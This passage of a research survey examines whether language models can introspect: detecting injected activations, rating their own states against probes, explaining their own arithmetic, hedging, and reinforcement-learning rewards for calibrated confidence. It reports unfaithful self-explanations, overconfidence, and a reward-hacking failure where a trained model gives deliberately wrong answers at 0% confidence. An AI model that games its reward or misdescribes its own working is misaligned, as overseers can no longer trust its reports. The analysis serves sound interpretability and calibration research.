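| Finished base model, layer 0 | 99.1% | 89.6% |
| Finished base model, layer 6 | 83.1% | 37.7% |

Early in OLMo's training, a probe could read the injection's location from the activations almost perfectly, but the model's answers were no better than chance. By the end, the model had learned to report most of what the probe could read, without any instruction tuning. In Macar and colleagues' test, the base version of Gemma could not tell injection trials from controls. But Gemma had to say whether there was an injection, while OLMo always had to choose a sentence. A model that says yes too readily can fail at detecting injections and still choose the right sentence.

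Probe results should be interpreted cautiously because a probe can find the altered sentence even in an untrained network. Such a network has learned nothing, so the probe must be reading a trace that the architecture itself carries forward. Rubin and colleagues conclude that a model can use a surface-level signal to locate an injection without necessarily being able to report other parts of its computation, such as why it gave an answer.

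The gap between activations and reports also appears in larger models. On trials where Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B denied detecting anything, Lederman and Mahowald converted the activations at each layer into token probabilities, as if that layer were the last. In the middle layers, the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than on control trials. The late layers then suppressed "yes", much as the gates in Gemma would.

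*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) tested whether eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters could tell when part of their computation had been changed, for example by scaling or replacing activations. Ferrara made the changes while the models answered ordinary benchmark questions, then asked them whether anything had changed. No model reliably distinguished these trials from sham trials without a change. In the largest dataset, 11,216 pairs of trials from Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, the AUROC was 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance.

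In a smaller set of trials, Qwen always reported no change. Mistral reported a change on 95% of the altered trials but also on 89% of the sham ones, so its reports barely distinguished the two. Yet linear probes at the altered layer identified the altered trials with 96% accuracy in Qwen and 75% in Mistral, and probes at later layers made no errors. A version of Qwen that Ferrara fine-tuned to report such changes was right on all 200 of its test trials, so the test can register a correct report.

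This does not contradict the positive results, because Ferrara mostly damaged or replaced activations instead of adding a concept, and tested most models at one layer and one strength. In OLMo, moving the injection from layer 0 to layer 6 lowered accuracy from 90% to 38%. We can infer little about other settings from a failure at one, or about typical settings from a success at the best of many.

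### Confidence in a report about activations

In most of these experiments, the model answers yes or no or gives a position. Only Ferrara's also has the model state its confidence in its report and scores that confidence, using AUROC to measure how well it separates correct reports from incorrect ones. The AUROC was clearly above chance for two of the eight models, at 0.647 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.587 for GLM-4-9B. These were the two highest of the eight estimates and were not corrected for that selection. Ferrara considers only Qwen's result established.

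Qwen's answer was always that nothing had changed, so it was right on every sham trial and wrong on every altered one. However, its confidence averaged 86% on sham trials and 62% on altered ones.

Altering the activations may lower Qwen's confidence without Qwen even partly detecting the change, because the alteration also disturbs whatever computation produces the confidence rating, and a disturbed model may give lower ratings for any answer. Qwen's confidence was also badly calibrated. Its average confidence across 190 scored reports was about 74%, but only 51% of the reports were correct, so its ECE must have been at least 0.23.

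## Asking a model to rate its own state or explain its own working

In the injection experiments, researchers know what the model should report because they created the state. But when a model rates its interest at 7 out of 9 in an ordinary conversation, researchers have to find something inside the model to compare the rating with.

### Ratings from 0 to 9

*Quantitative Introspection in Language Models* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) compared models' ratings of their own states with probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. The wellbeing probe, for example, is a direction that separates a model's activations when it is told to be happy from its activations when it is told to be sad.

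The first version of the paper was optimistic about self-ratings. In Llama 3.2 3B, the ratings had rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.76 with probe scores taken before the question. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probe explained up to about 93% of the variance in the ratings. A revised version, retitled *Don't Ask*, tests eight Llama, Gemma and Qwen models on 100 ten-turn conversations each and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion.

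Gemini 2.5 Flash played the user in these conversations. Sixty were about everyday topics such as sourdough baking, and the other 40 were about topics, such as another rejected job application, chosen to bring out a particular state. After each of the model's replies, the researchers added one question to a copy of the conversation, such as how happy the model was "right now", and computed the expected value of its one-digit answer. The original conversation continued without the question.

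They read the probes at three points:

- Before the question, averaged over the reply the model had just written.
- After the question, at the token where the model starts its answer.
- In the original conversation, at the token where the model starts its next reply, which shows its state at the same kind of position when nobody has asked for a rating.

Where the association was positive and significant, the probe explained about 2% of the variance in the ratings before the question (a correlation of about 0.14) and 13.6% after it (about 0.37). These figures exclude cases with no association or a negative one, so they probably make the ratings look better than they are.

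The revised analysis also adjusts for turn number, which may explain part of the change from the first version. If a model's ratings and probe scores both tend to rise over ten turns, they will correlate across the whole conversation, even if, at a given turn, the model doesn't give higher ratings in conversations where its probe score is higher.

### How the question changes the state

To measure the effect of the question, Martorell and Bianchi compared the probe score after it with the score at the start of the next ordinary reply:

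displacement = (average after the question − average at the next reply) / standard deviation at the next reply

The median shift in the probed states was 3.1 standard deviations. A question about the length of the model's last reply also shifted them, so the effect doesn't depend on asking about feelings. All the questions called for only a single digit, and preparing to write a digit may by itself put a model in a different state from preparing to chat.

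Besides shifting the probe scores, the question reduced the differences between conversations. Typically, the scores after it were only a fifth as spread out as those at the next reply. The weak association with the earlier scores also suggests that the ratings don't preserve the order of the original states. A constant shift alone would do little harm, because it would leave both the differences and the order unchanged.

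Even the 13.6% could overstate what the ratings reveal. The model computes the rating at the same token where the researchers take the later reading, so the probe may partly detect the digit the model is about to write. The model could attend to the tokens from before the question, but Martorell and Bianchi found no strong evidence that it does.

### Does a rating follow its own state?

Steering a model along a probe's direction changed the model's rating of its own state as expected. This is evidence that the rating depends causally on something the probe measures, as Comșa and Shanahan's definition of introspection requires. But it doesn't show that the model's happiness rating depends more on happiness than on other states.

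In fact, a rating was often more strongly associated with the probe for another state than with its own. Averaged over the four states, the association with the rating's own probe was weaker than the association with the strongest of the other three in six of the seven Llama and Gemma models. Some of this would happen by chance, because the highest of three noisy values tends to beat a single one, so the researchers also compared the results with shuffled data. The correlations between ratings avoid this problem:

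| Comparison | Average correlation or range of associations |
|---|---|
| Ratings of different states at the same turn | 0.23 |
| Probe scores for different states, before the question | −0.10 |
| Probe scores for different states, after the question | 0.02 |
| Model's rating of itself and of "the assistant" | 0.31 to 0.44 |
| Model's rating of itself and of the user | 0.27 to 0.38 |

The model's ratings of different states tended to rise and fall together, although the probed states did not. This could happen if the model generally gives higher numbers in some conversations than in others. Its ratings of itself were also almost as closely related to its ratings of the user as to its ratings of "the assistant", another name for itself. For focus, they were more closely related to its ratings of the user.

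Larger models did better on some of these tests. They gave less similar ratings to different states and distinguished themselves from the user more clearly. But their ratings did not follow the matching probe more closely than the other probes, and the association between the ratings and the state before the question did not increase with size. The largest model had 27 billion parameters, and all the models ran in compressed 4-bit form, so frontier models could behave differently.

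The probes may measure tone rather than an internal mood. The happiness probe was built using instructions to express happiness mostly through phrasing. Martorell and Bianchi accept this possibility, but argue that a rating is a poor measure if it doesn't even track the tone of the model's last reply.

Researchers who use such ratings should therefore record the model's activations before asking the question, and compare each rating with probe readings for several states. They should also ask the model the same question about someone else, such as the user. If the model's own state correlates at least as strongly with its rating of the user as with its rating of itself, the word "you" in the question has made little difference.

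### Applying the test to confidence

Martorell and Bianchi did not run this test on stated confidence, but they cite two results that suggest confidence may do better on it. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma computes information about its confidence before anyone asks for a rating, and that changing this information changes the rating. Zhang and colleagues found that requesting a rating hardly changes the answer probabilities of instruction-tuned models.

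These results cover the first part of the test, the state before the question, but they do not show whether a confidence rating tracks confidence more closely than it tracks other things, such as familiarity with the subject. To test this, one could ask the model, in separate copies of the conversation, how confident it is, how familiar the subject is and how interesting it finds the question, then compare each rating with probes read at the newline after the answer. If all three ratings tracked the familiarity probe equally well, the confidence rating would not be a specific measure of confidence.

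### Ratings in welfare assessments

Anthropic asks its models about their own states for the welfare assessments in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. In automated interviews, a model discusses its circumstances and rates how it feels about them. The card for Claude Opus 5 describes the model's view of its circumstances as stable and mildly positive, and its self-rated sentiment was among the highest and most consistent of the models compared. The June card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes that model's sentiment as roughly neutral.

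Consistent ratings could mean that the model has a stable state or that it has learned a standard answer. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, argues that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, responded to welfare questions as if it had been trained to answer them. Sensitivity to the model's circumstances would be better evidence of a state than consistency, because a rating that reflects a state should change when the state does.

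The card for Claude Mythos 5 compares the model's self-ratings with its activations. According to Martorell and Bianchi, self-rated sentiment correlated at most moderately with emotion probes, and Anthropic read the probes only after the question. The timing matters because their own results show that a rating can agree with the model's state after the question while revealing little about its state before it.

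Anthropic also estimates its models' mood without asking them. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic graded training transcripts from 1 (negative) to 7 (positive), and the average was 4.37, compared with 4.25 for Mythos 5. An automated tool also classed about 20,000 conversations from the Claude website as neutral (74.5%), positive (24.0%) or negative (1.5%). Task failure accounted for 90.3% of the negative ones. This avoids disturbing the model with a question, but it measures the mood that the text expresses, which training also shapes.

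In the transcripts, a model's response was three to five times more likely to express distress when the model was very uncertain and kept reversing its answer. Researchers could count these reversals and compare them with the model's own ratings of its uncertainty or frustration.

Some self-ratings cannot be calibrated because there is no accepted standard for judging them right or wrong. For example, Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 5* that the model estimated a 41% chance that it is a moral patient (a being whose interests matter morally), while Mythos had estimated 24%.

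Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models*, asked whether models believe what they say about being sentient, which may be an easier question to answer. They put about 130 questions about subjective experience to open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters and checked the replies with classifiers trained on the models' activations. The models denied being sentient, and the classifiers gave no clear evidence that the denials were untruthful. But such a classifier can at most show whether a model believes its denial, not whether the denial is true. It may also be unreliable on questions about experience, because classifiers trained to detect truth often fail on new subjects.

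### Explaining how it reached an answer

Researchers can sometimes check a model's explanation of its method directly against its computation. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the size of the sum, another worked out that the last digit must be 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

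The answer was right, and high confidence in it would have been justified, but the explanation did not describe what the network had done. The model had probably learned the explanation from text about arithmetic, separately from learning to add. By Lindsey's standard the explanation is not grounded, because the model would presumably have given the same one if its computation had been different. The explanation could still help someone check the sum by hand.

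Tracing a computation like this takes a lot of work, so researchers rarely know the true method. Dillon Plunkett and colleagues got around this in 2025 by training models to make decisions in a known way. The models learned to choose between options, such as two flats, by giving each attribute a particular weight:

value of an option = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x₁ might be the amount of natural light, and w₁ would be how much it counts. The researchers set the weights at random, then asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. The models' reports tracked the weights they had learned.

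The weights were random, which rules out the most obvious explanation for the report, that the model guessed them from ordinary text. A model could guess from such text that people like natural light, but not that it had learned to value light half as much as ceiling height. The models also gave their reports without seeing the choices they had trained on.

This doesn't contradict the addition result, because a weight describes how much an attribute affects the choice, while the explanation of the sum describes the steps taken to reach the answer. A model could correctly report that light counts twice as much as quiet and still give a false account of how it compared two flats. It may also have learned its preferences as facts about itself, which it could report without observing any decision. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations can help an outsider predict a model's decisions a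 little better, but that doesn't require an accurate account of the steps either.

### Hedges about introspection itself

Models' self-reports often include caveats such as "I cannot be sure I have access to this". Mowshowitz reports that in 97% of cases, Claude Opus 5's answers included a caveat that its self-reports were unreliable because it cannot introspect. In 74% of cases, they included a caveat that it might be answering positively only because of its training.

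A model's statement that it can't access its internal states is no better evidence of introspection than a fluent description of its feelings. *Introspection in LLMs* considers what a model would say if it could not introspect, and notes that statements like "I can't access my internal states" are probably uncommon in training data. A model without introspection might therefore describe its feelings as fluently as people do, and it might also hedge if developers trained it to.

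A hedge that appears with almost every self-report doesn't help the user decide which reports to trust, just as the imaginary model A didn't help by always stating 90% confidence. The hedge may still be true, if most of the model's reports are unreliable. But to help the user tell them apart, it has to appear more often with inaccurate reports than with accurate ones.

Testing this requires reports that researchers can mark right or wrong. If we treat unhedged reports as more confident than hedged ones, we can compute an AUROC for hedges just as for yes-or-no reports of an injection. For example, if a model makes 50 right reports and 50 wrong ones, and hedges on 10 of the right ones and 35 of the wrong ones, the AUROC is 0.75. If it hedged on 97 of the 100 reports, the AUROC would be only 0.53 even if the three unhedged reports were all right.

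Rubin and colleagues' experiment with OLMo would be a good setting for the test. OLMo located the altered sentence far more often when the injection was at layer 0 than at layer 6, so an informative hedge should appear more often at layer 6. Within each layer, it should also accompany wrong answers more often than right ones. The question is the same in both cases, which matters because a model might otherwise hedge whenever a question mentions feelings or consciousness, and those might also happen to be the questions it answers badly.

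Researchers should also ask the model to report on another model's state. If it hedges as often and on the same items, the hedging probably reflects the difficulty of the questions rather than doubt about its access to its own state.

Ferrara ran a version of this test with numerical confidence ratings instead of hedges, and only Qwen2.5-7B's ratings clearly separated right reports from wrong ones. A model's hedges could separate them better or worse than its ratings do. A model can also express doubt about its introspection but not about its answers. Opus 5 nearly always warned that its self-reports were unreliable, yet Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which it confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

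## Training a model to report its uncertainty, and checking the gain

Models often state high confidence in doubtful answers, partly because their training rarely rewards anything else. Reasoning models are trained largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a problem many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. On maths and factual questions, the score is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

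### Why rewarding right answers is not enough

Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If its answer has a chance q of being right and it states a confidence of p, its average reward is q whatever the value of p, so training doesn't push p towards q. This reward also encourages guessing, because a wrong answer scores no worse than "I don't know".

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B in this way on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. The model then got 63% of test questions right, with an ECE of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model that said "100%" after every answer would get the same scores. The researchers asked for the model's confidence with a sentence it had not seen in training, which may explain part of the problem.

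Rewarding a model for right answers can also distort confidence measured from token probabilities. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, point out that a model maximises this reward by putting all its probability on a single correct response. When they trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems, its average confidence, apparently computed from token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

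### A reward for honest confidence

Damani and colleagues add a penalty based on the Brier score. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

c − (p − c)²

A right answer earns 1 − (1 − p)², and a wrong one earns −p². The average reward is therefore

q[1 − (1 − p)²] − (1 − q)p² = q² − (p − q)²

The last term is zero only when p = q, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. It then earns q² on average, which is higher for answers more likely to be right. If St Louis has a 60% chance of being right and Chicago 30%, a model that states these chances earns an average of 0.36 for St Louis and 0.09 for Chicago. Claiming 95% confidence in St Louis would lower the average for St Louis to about 0.24.

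Without the reward for correctness, the model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. When the researchers trained a model on the Brier penalty alone, its accuracy fell to zero.

A logarithmic penalty can cause the same failure even with the reward for correctness. An honest model would earn q + q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q), which is −0.19 when q is 0.5. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0, so it scores higher whenever q is below about 0.65. In a guessing game designed to be very uncertain, a model trained with this penalty learned to give an invalid answer with 0% confidence almost every time. On HotpotQA, however, the logarithmic penalty worked nearly as well as the Brier penalty.

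### Results in and out of domain

In reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence rating. The table gives results for HotpotQA and averages across six other datasets, which cover trivia, science, maths and common sense. The classifier is a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B, trained to judge the answers of the model that was rewarded only for being right.

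| Model trained on HotpotQA | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets | ECE, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Rewarded for right answers | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| The same, with classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

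RLCR improved both calibration and discrimination with little loss of accuracy. But much of the improvement on HotpotQA came from lower confidence ratings. RLCR's Brier score there was 0.21, compared with 0.37 for the model rewarded only for right answers, and rating every answer 62% would have lowered that model's score to 0.24. The token probabilities of that model's answers had an AUROC of 0.72 there, slightly higher than that of RLCR's ratings, but they did worse on the other datasets (0.60).

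Discrimination carried over to the other datasets better than calibration did. An ECE of 0.21 is still high, and the model sometimes gave high ratings to several answers that could not all be right.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained on 15,000 maths problems. RLCR's AUROC on maths was 0.67, well below the classifier's 0.78, and on datasets outside maths it was 0.60.

Telling the RLCR model to skip its uncertainty analysis on HotpotQA raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the model trained without the RLCR reward to write such an analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The reward therefore contributed much more to the gain than the written analysis did.

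### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

RLCR gives each response a single score for both correctness and calibration, so the model's confidence rating affects how strongly training reinforces its reasoning. A right answer earns 0.99 if the model rates it at 90% but only 0.36 if it rates it at 20%, even if the reasoning is identical. Ma and colleagues argue that combining the two goals is harmful because they conflict in an overconfident model. The model tends to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, so training it to produce more right answers also raises its average confidence, which is already too high.

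Their derivation treats the model's accuracy as fixed, but accuracy also rises during training. Suppose a model gets a question right in 40% of attempts, and states 90% confidence when it is right and 80% when it is wrong. Its average confidence is 84%, which is 44 points too high. If it learns to get the question right half the time, its average confidence rises to 85%, but the gap shrinks to 35 points. So the two goals need not conflict, though combining them in one score could still make training less stable.

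DCPO trains the reasoning and the answer with a reward for correctness, and uses a separate reward to train only the confidence rating. The model attempts each problem eight times. The target for each attempt's rating combines the share of the eight attempts that were right with whether that attempt was right. The confidence reward is the negative of the absolute difference between the rating and the target.

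Unlike the Brier penalty, an absolute difference does not guarantee that a model does best by stating its true chance of being right. Suppose the two parts of the target have equal weight, and 60% of attempts are right. The target is 0.8 for a right attempt and 0.3 for a wrong one. A model that can't tell which attempts are right does best by always stating 80%, even though its true chance is 60%.

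Averaged over five maths benchmarks, DCPO still did best:

| Qwen3-8B | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| Rewarded for right answers | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |

DCPO's advantage over RLCR was mainly in accuracy. Ma and colleagues say that RLCR sacrifices accuracy for calibration, but having to state confidence lowered accuracy even without RLCR. The model rewarded only for right answers scored 60.4% when it did not have to state its confidence and 57.4% when it did. When both models had to state their confidence, the RLCR model scored less than one point lower on average, although it scored seven points lower on one of the harder tests.

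Damani and colleagues had less success with separate training. They took a model already trained on right answers and then trained only its analysis and rating. Its ECE was 0.08 and its AUROC 0.53, compared with 0.03 and 0.69 for RLCR. They suggest that this model may have been a poor starting point. DCPO avoids this problem by training both parts at the same time.

### A final rating or a marker during reasoning

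In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained one model to state its confidence after answering, and another to write a marker during its reasoning whenever it was unsure. The reward for the stated confidence p is 2p − p² if the answer is right and −p² if it is wrong, which is the RLCR reward written differently.

On factual questions, the training lowered ECE from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166. Accuracy was 35.8%, so giving every answer the same rating would have produced a Brier score of at least 0.23. The trained model's ratings must therefore carry some information about which answers are right. In a comparison with other methods, the training cut the share of wrong answers rated above 50% from 88.5% to 3.2%, while adjusting the original ratings after the fact left that share above 50%.

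The marker has a different reward. A right answer earns 5 without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer earns −2 without it and 0 with it. Under these rewards, a model should use the marker when its chance of being right is below 57%. Like a decision to abstain, the marker therefore shows only which side of a threshold the model is on.

Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5% with this training, but the share of responses that included a final answer also rose, from 59% to nearly 100%. If only responses with a final answer could count as right, the original model was right in 30% of those. The gain may therefore come entirely from finishing more answers.

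A probe on the activations near the marker then determined whether the system searched for more information. The system flagged 88% of wrong answers and about a quarter of right ones. But a probe on the untrained model flagged 86% of its wrong answers and 28% of its right ones, so the training hardly improved detection.

### Teaching models to say whether they know

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) ask a model a trivia question in one conversation and whether it knows the answer in another. The pair of replies earns one point if the answer is right and one if the yes-or-no report matches the outcome. If the answer has probability q of being right, saying "yes" earns 2q points on average and saying "no" earns 1, so the model should say "yes" when q is above 0.5.

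Because the reward depends on two separate conversations, they did not use ordinary gradient training. They made 32 copies of the model, added random noise to each copy's weights, scored the copies on 256 questions, and moved the original weights towards the noise that had improved the scores. They repeated this 750 times.

A version of d′ measures discrimination by comparing how often the model says "yes" when its answer is right and when it is wrong. For Qwen2.5 3B, d′ rose from 0.29 to 1.02, slightly above GPT-5.2's 0.94. AUROC, computed from the probabilities of "yes" and "no", rose from 0.60 to 0.75.

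The 1.5B model's d′ rose almost as much, from 0.20 to 0.93, but its AUROC rose only from 0.67 to 0.75. Its token probabilities already contained much of the information that its original yes-or-no replies lacked, so training worked partly by getting that information into the replies.

The gains also appeared on three other factual datasets. They were smaller on science questions that require some reasoning, where d′ rose from 0.25 to 0.39 for the 3B model.

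In another test, the researchers taught the 1.5B model half of a set of facts about invented events, then trained it to report its uncertainty on ordinary trivia. Its d′ on the invented facts rose from 0.20 to 0.65. The events' fame can't explain this rise, since they were invented. But the model learned the facts as questions and answers, so it might have recognised questions it had trained on without judging whether it could answer them.

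### A registered failure and a later rescue

In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli tried to train Gemma 3 4B to state in one reply the confidence that would otherwise be estimated from ten sampled answers. Cacioli preregistered the plan, including the results that would end the project. For each trivia question, the model's confidence target depended on how many of the ten answers were correct, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The target measures accuracy rather than agreement, so a model that gave the same wrong answer ten times would get a target of 5%.

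To avoid training on wrong answers, the training set included only questions where the model's most common answer was right. That left 1,107 of 2,000 questions, most with a target confidence of 95%. With almost no examples of low confidence, the model learned to state high confidence every time. Its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and its accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%, results that called for stopping under the registered rule.

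In an exploratory analysis, Cacioli then tried again with all 2,000 questions. The AUROC rose to 0.774, while a model trained on the same targets in shuffled order scored 0.501, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the gain. But the new model almost always stated either 5% or 95%. It was right 22.3% of the time when it said 5% and 77.1% when it said 95%, which gives an ECE of about 0.18. Accuracy again fell by 7.5 points. A probe on the original model's middle-layer activations had reached an AUROC of 0.837, so the ratings still left out some of the available information.

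The evidence that the gain transfers to other questions is weak. On MMLU, which was not in the training data, AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.616, but accuracy also rose from 54.2% to 77.4%, which is hard to attribute to training on confidence in trivia answers. The models' answer formats also differed so much that Cacioli had to use different programs to read them, and the shuffled model gave a readable answer to only 66 of 498 questions.

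### Training reports about activations

In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) trained small Llama models to report where researchers had injected a concept. They avoided yes-or-no questions because injections made Llama 3.1 8B more likely to answer "yes", as had happened with Mistral-22B in Godet's experiment.

Instead, they injected a concept into one of ten sentences and trained the model to identify that sentence. Averaged over layers and injection strengths, the 1B model's accuracy rose from 9.6%, about chance, to 60.6%. The gains were smaller for the 3B model (14.4% to 34.7%) and the 8B model (16.8% to 28.3%). Varying the injection layer during training worked much better than keeping it fixed.

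They also asked the models which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, a task not used in training. The 1B model's best average score rose from 30.2% to 52.2%. The paper presents this as generalization, but chance is 50%, so the model only went from below chance to about chance. At its best layer and strength, though, its score rose from 49.9% to 100%, so the training transferred to some settings.

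### Four checks on a claimed gain

A lower ECE after training could mean that a model judges its answers better, or only that it states lower numbers. Four checks help to separate these possibilities:

1. Measure discrimination as well as ECE, and compare the Brier score with that of a constant rating. Park and colleagues' tests of an existing calibration method show why. It cut the 3B model's ECE from 0.733 to 0.021 but raised its AUROC only from 0.60 to 0.64.
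2. Test the model in a new domain without further training. If the ratings only reflect which topics were hard in the training data, the gain should largely disappear.
3. Train another model on the same questions and marks to predict the first model's correctness, and show it the first model's answers but not its activations. If it does equally well, the gain may be useful but is not evidence of privileged access. Outside models trained on other models' records have often matched self-prediction.
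4. Alter an internal signal and see whether the report follows. The alteration should have a larger effect than an equally large change that leaves the signal alone.

The table shows which checks each study passed.

| Training | Discrimination | New domain | Another model as control | Altered signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | Passed | Passed, but ECE stayed high | Partly | Not reported |
| DCPO | Passed | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
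| Final confidence rating | Passed, by Brier score | Not reported | Not reported | Suggestive only |
| Marker during reasoning | Little better than a probe without training | Not reported | Not reported | Suggestive only |
| Saying whether it knows | Passed | Passed | Not reported | Not reported |
| Gemma 3 4B, registered plan | Failed | – | – | – |
| Gemma 3 4B, later attempt | Passed | Weak evidence | Shuffled targets only | Not reported |
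| Locating injections | Passed | Only at some settings | Not reported | Passed |

RLCR comes closest to passing the third check because its classifier is a separate model that reads only the question and the response. But the classifier judged a different model's answers, so its AUROC and RLCR's are not directly comparable. The classifier also did better than RLCR on maths. A proper control would use a classifier to judge the RLCR model's own answers.

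The injection study passes the fourth check by design, because the correct report depends on where the researchers altered the activations. This result shows that the model can report an injected signal, but it doesn't show that the model can report its own uncertainty. The model may also have learned to read a simple trace of the injection, which Rubin and colleagues' probes could do even in an untrained network. Guo and colleagues altered activations in their trained models, but only at a single token, and they treat the results as suggestive.

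To check for a gain in stated confidence, one could repeat Kumaran and colleagues' activation swaps, at the newline after the answer, on the model before and after training. The donor activations should come from questions the model usually gets wrong, not from answers it rated low, because the test is whether its ratings follow information about accuracy. If training improved the model's use of that information in its ratings, the swap should lower the rating more in the trained model than in the original. A swap between questions of similar accuracy should have little effect in either model.
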